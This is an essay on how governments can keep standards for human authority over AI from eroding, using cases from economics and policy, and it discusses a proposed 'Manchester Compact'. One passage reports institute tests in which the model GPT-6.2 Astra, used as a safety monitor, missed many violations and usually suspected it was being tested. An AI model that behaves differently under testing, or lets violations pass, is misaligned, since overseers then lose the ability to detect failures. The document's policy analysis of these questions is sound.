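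A threat to switch off an AI system can fail in the same way. Suppose a benefits agency can spend £1 million to keep enough trained staff to take over from its system. If people lose effective control of the system, leaving it on will do £10 million of damage. Switching it off will cost £2 million if the agency has kept the staff, and £50 million if it hasn't, because benefit payments will stop. Keeping the staff is worth the money if the chance of losing control is above one in eight, so the government announces that it will switch off any system people can't control. But if the agency has let its staff go when control is lost, switching the system off will cost £40 million more than leaving it on, and the government will grant a waiver. An agency that expects this has little reason to keep the staff.

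Kydland and Prescott proposed binding governments to rules instead of leaving them discretion. Many countries tried something similar for inflation by giving independent central banks control of interest rates. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear sign of slower growth or higher unemployment. Adam Posen objected that countries with powerful opponents of inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent bank, so independence may explain less of the low inflation than it appears to.

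An independent regulator for AI would still face the £50 million bill, so I expect a smaller and earlier penalty to work better. The regulator could inspect the reserve staff every quarter and, if there are too few, stop the agency from moving new cases to the system until the agency has rehired. Carrying out that threat would cost little, so people are more likely to believe it.

### Rules that stay the same while the world changes

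A standard can also fail without anyone breaking a promise. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), the political scientist Jacob Hacker argued that American social programmes protected people less than before, even though attempts to cut them had mostly failed. Employers were offering less secure health insurance and pensions, and Congress didn't extend public programmes to compensate. Hacker called this policy drift. Unlike in Meadows' trap, the standard stays the same. The federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and was still $7.25 in 2025. Prices had risen by about half by then, so it bought a third less.

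Suppose the law requires an official to sign every benefits decision. Ten officials with 400 hours each per quarter can spend 24 minutes on each of 10,000 decisions. If AI makes it easier to reassess people more often and the number of decisions rises to 80,000, they have three minutes for each. The agency still obeys the same law, but the officials no longer have time to read the files.

Policy drift helps the opponents of a rule, because they only need to block updates to it. This is a risk in entrenching a minimum for human authority, since a rule that takes a two-thirds majority to weaken usually takes the same majority to update.

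### When other states don't follow

Two governments might both want officers to check every target an AI system proposes, yet both drop the checks because each expects the other to act faster. Something like this has happened with corporate taxes. The average statutory rate among the countries the OECD tracks fell from 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2023, partly because governments competed for investment.

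Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel described how exporters adopted the strict rules of rich markets such as Germany and California to keep selling there, and then sometimes supported similar rules at home.

The pressure that rival countries put on a standard depends on the decision it covers. A country won't lose a war or an export market because its neighbour's benefits office employs fewer officials, so the main threat to a minimum there is budget cuts. Pressure from rivals is much stronger in armed forces and AI research, where a government may think that being a few months slower would be dangerous.

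### Making the law harder to change

The most direct protection is to require more votes to change the standard. In 2009 Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution, which limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of GDP. Amending it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament. Public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, although low interest rates and steady growth helped. In 2023 the constitutional court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The US Congress has repeatedly made similar moves without being stopped.

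If the debt brake's limit was mistaken, Germany's two-thirds rule also kept the mistake in place for years. Many economists blamed the debt brake for neglected railways and bridges. In March 2025 its critics got the votes to exempt most defence spending and create a €500 billion infrastructure fund, but they had to use the outgoing parliament, because opponents in the new one would have had enough seats to block them.

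How well a no-backsliding rule protects a standard depends largely on whether it binds whoever wants to weaken the standard. The American rule for appliances restrained the energy department but not Congress. EU law can bind national parliaments. In a 2021 case about Malta, the Court of Justice held that a member state can't change its laws in ways that reduce its protection of the rule of law, including judicial independence. Later that year the court fined Poland €1 million a day for refusing to suspend a chamber that disciplined judges. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, though critics thought its replacement was little better.

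A no-backsliding rule can also tempt a government to start with a low standard, as China may have done with its climate pledge. Because any protected rule is hard to correct, its content matters a great deal. If a constitution required officials to sign every benefits decision, they would have to keep signing even once their corrections did more harm than good. A right to appeal to a person, or a duty to keep enough staff to run the service without AI, would stay useful for longer. Legislators could also allow exceptions but put the burden of proof on whoever wants one, much as with the two-pilot rule.

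### Measurement and automatic consequences

An independent measurement makes it harder to hide that a standard has slipped. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the effects of government budgets, had the most influence when a government ignored it. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing the office's forecast. Investors sold British government bonds, the Bank of England had to step in, and within a month the government reversed most of the cuts. The missing forecast was only one cause, since the cuts were large and some pension funds were badly exposed. But in 2024 Parliament made it much harder for a government to announce big tax or spending changes without a forecast.

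In that case, investors reacted within days. The wetland surveys and the federal school test were also independent, but politicians mostly tolerated the results. Investors won't sell a country's bonds when its officials stop reading files, so a measure of human authority probably needs some other consequence attached to it. It also needs regular review, because official status gives weight to bad measures, such as a count of signatures, as well as good ones.

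An automatic consequence changes what happens if politicians do nothing. A 2011 budget law required across-the-board spending cuts unless Congress agreed on savings of its own. Congress didn't agree, and in March 2013 about $85 billion of cuts began. In April air traffic controllers had to take unpaid leave, flights ran late, and Congress found the money to pay them within a week. About 57,000 poor children also lost their places in Head Start, a preschool programme, because of the cuts, and Congress didn't restore the programme's money until the following January.

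Unlike many earlier threats, this one was carried out, but the cuts lasted longest where the people they hurt had little influence. An automatic shutdown of a benefits system would have the same flaw, because claimants would miss payments while managers kept their salaries. A fairer rule might freeze the agency's spending on further automation until officials again caught enough of the errors planted to test them. Even that could do harm if the test was wrong, by delaying a system that made fewer mistakes.

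### Supporters and rivals

Laws last longer when some group would lose from their repeal. *Reforms at Risk* (Eric Patashnik, 2008) compares what happened to several American reforms after they passed. Airline deregulation lasted because it reshaped the industry and companies built their businesses around it. The 1986 tax reform, which closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, created no comparable group of defenders, and lobbyists got many loopholes back. The nurses who defended California's staffing ratios fit the same pattern.

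A standard for human authority over AI has a particular problem, because its obvious defenders are the officials who make the decisions, and every round of automation leaves fewer of them. A minimum staffing requirement helps to keep its own supporters in their jobs, as the nurse ratios do, whereas a promise of "meaningful" involvement may leave only a few reviewers and some campaigners to object when it weakens.

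But supporters can keep a rule in place after its purpose has gone. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no such boiler, but a 1937 agreement kept firemen on many American diesels. Their unions argued that a second person made trains safer. A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that most freight trains could run without them, but railways could remove most of the jobs only after an act of Congress and compulsory arbitration. A rule requiring an official to approve an AI system's proposals could likewise outlast its purpose if the system is excellent and the official approves everything.

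When rivals commit to a standard together, each has less reason to fear being the only one to keep it. The best evidence is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Cheap substitutes also made the treaty much easier to keep.

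The global minimum tax on large companies uses a similar method. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15% rate in 2021, and the G20 endorsed it. If one country taxes a company less, others may collect the difference, so undercutting them brings much less reward. Most of the largest economies outside the United States and China adopted the tax. The United States objected and threatened retaliation. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules, which shows that the most powerful country can win an exception to a commitment that binds many others.

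Rivals also need to be able to check each other's compliance. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch them do it. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of violating it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to establish whether an officer had thought about a target before approving it. A mistaken shared standard can also be hard to correct, because every party can demand something in return for changing it.

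### What the public wants

Public support would make most of these devices easier to adopt. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how big a role, if any, AI should play in various activities. About 70% accepted some role for AI in looking for fraud in government benefits claims, but 60% wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. This difference is close to the distinction between authority over individual decisions and authority over goals.

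British polls show broad support for regulating AI. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the blogger oliritchie, lists three. In early 2025, 78% thought the government should regulate AI; that December, 89% wanted a new independent regulator; and in 2026, 85% thought Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure. In the last poll, support was 79% even among the 16% of people most hopeful about AI. The essay gives no sample sizes or full questions, and the rise from 78% to 89% may mean little because the questions differed. None of the three polls was specifically about keeping people in charge of decisions.

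Public support for AI rules seems to hold even when people are told the rules could slow AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

Slower progress is a distant concern for most people, though. Their behaviour suggests that many might not accept a more immediate burden, such as waiting six more weeks for a benefit or paying higher taxes, so that an official could decide the claim. Users of Anthropic's programming agent can read every request before they approve it, but they almost always just approve.

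Competition also weakens support for human authority. In survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. The study is old and covers only weapons, but governments cite their rivals most often in decisions about weapons.

### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent current proposal is the "Manchester Compact". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI, and that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact. The plan is to sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

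The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had just sent Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute's directors were worried that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

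According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the letter gives results from the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see a model's written reasoning. In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested. These figures matter for human authority because people increasingly rely on AI to detect when other AI has gone wrong.

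The Compact has no figures so far. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails in a sentence each. The last column below suggests how negotiators could make them measurable.

| Guardrail | What it leaves open | A possible measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Which people, how reliably and how fast | Share of planted faults that staff catch; number of decisions made before a stop takes effect |
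| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What counts as an incident, and as quick | Hours from discovery to report |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | What access they get, and what follows a bad result | Weeks of access before release; share of serious findings fixed |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | Whether to measure confidence or the good itself | None that is satisfactory, since a survey can't show whether trust is deserved |

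British officials can write a more definite rule. The same announcement promotes a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

The first guardrail comes closest to effective authority because it mentions both noticing a problem and acting on it. But it is mainly about whether AI obeys. If officials let an obedient system decide every case until nobody remembered how to do the work, the system would still be doing what people wanted. A standard against gradual disempowerment would also have to cover what people can do without the system.

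The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14–15 December, and these may include numbers. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's analysis, describes consensus on technical standards as Britain's first task at the G20.

If the Compact set nothing measurable, countries could comply with it by doing very little. In 2023 the G20's leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions" on governing AI. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave all twenty members it assessed a perfect score on this commitment. Tech Policy Press' *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* notes that the G20's 2019 AI principles were also non-binding.

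The AI Security Institute could supply independent measurement, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. But the institute belongs to a government department and, as oliritchie points out, can't compel companies to cooperate or to fix the problems it finds. Companies may become less willing to share their models as the findings get more embarrassing. ABC News reports that the American equivalent has about an eighth of the institute's budget.

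Britain could give the institute stronger powers at home. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants international agreement before it passes a dedicated law. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government that couldn't agree on how far its rules should go. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since British rules alone can't control models built in California or Hangzhou. But the delay also resembles Kydland and Prescott's problem, because a promise to regulate is easy to make before a government has to risk investment or access to the best models.

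On 4 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that backed a separate set of promises, ten principles for human-centred AI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles followed a meeting King Charles convened in Scotland. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains that they are voluntary and carry no penalties, but that people could later quote them back at the companies. Critics did this with Anthropic's commitment to pause after the company abandoned it, but Anthropic didn't restore it.

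### What the United States and China have said

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board. The G20 includes both, but the United States did not join the statement on AI at the group's 2025 summit in Johannesburg, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

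Trump's position had shifted somewhat by November, when he met President Xi in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. China's account, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Those statements committed the two countries to less than Biden and Xi did in 2024, when both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons.

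All three governments can now use nearly the same words, which makes a signed Compact more likely but leaves its requirements unclear. "Human control" could mean an officer examining each target or a general approving a list of a thousand. The term also doesn't specify which humans have control, so a small group of officials or executives could satisfy the requirement while everyone else lost influence.

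The September summit produced more concrete results, with the United States announcing a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Chatham House (2026) had recommended diplomatic back-channels in March, comparing them to the "red phones" of the Cold War. Such a channel could give people time to question a false warning before they act on it, but it doesn't set a minimum for human authority.

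*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) also suggests that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, it would help to have a tested standard ready beforehand. Governments that write one during an emergency are likely to lock in mistakes and will have little time to find out which of their officials can still do the work without AI.
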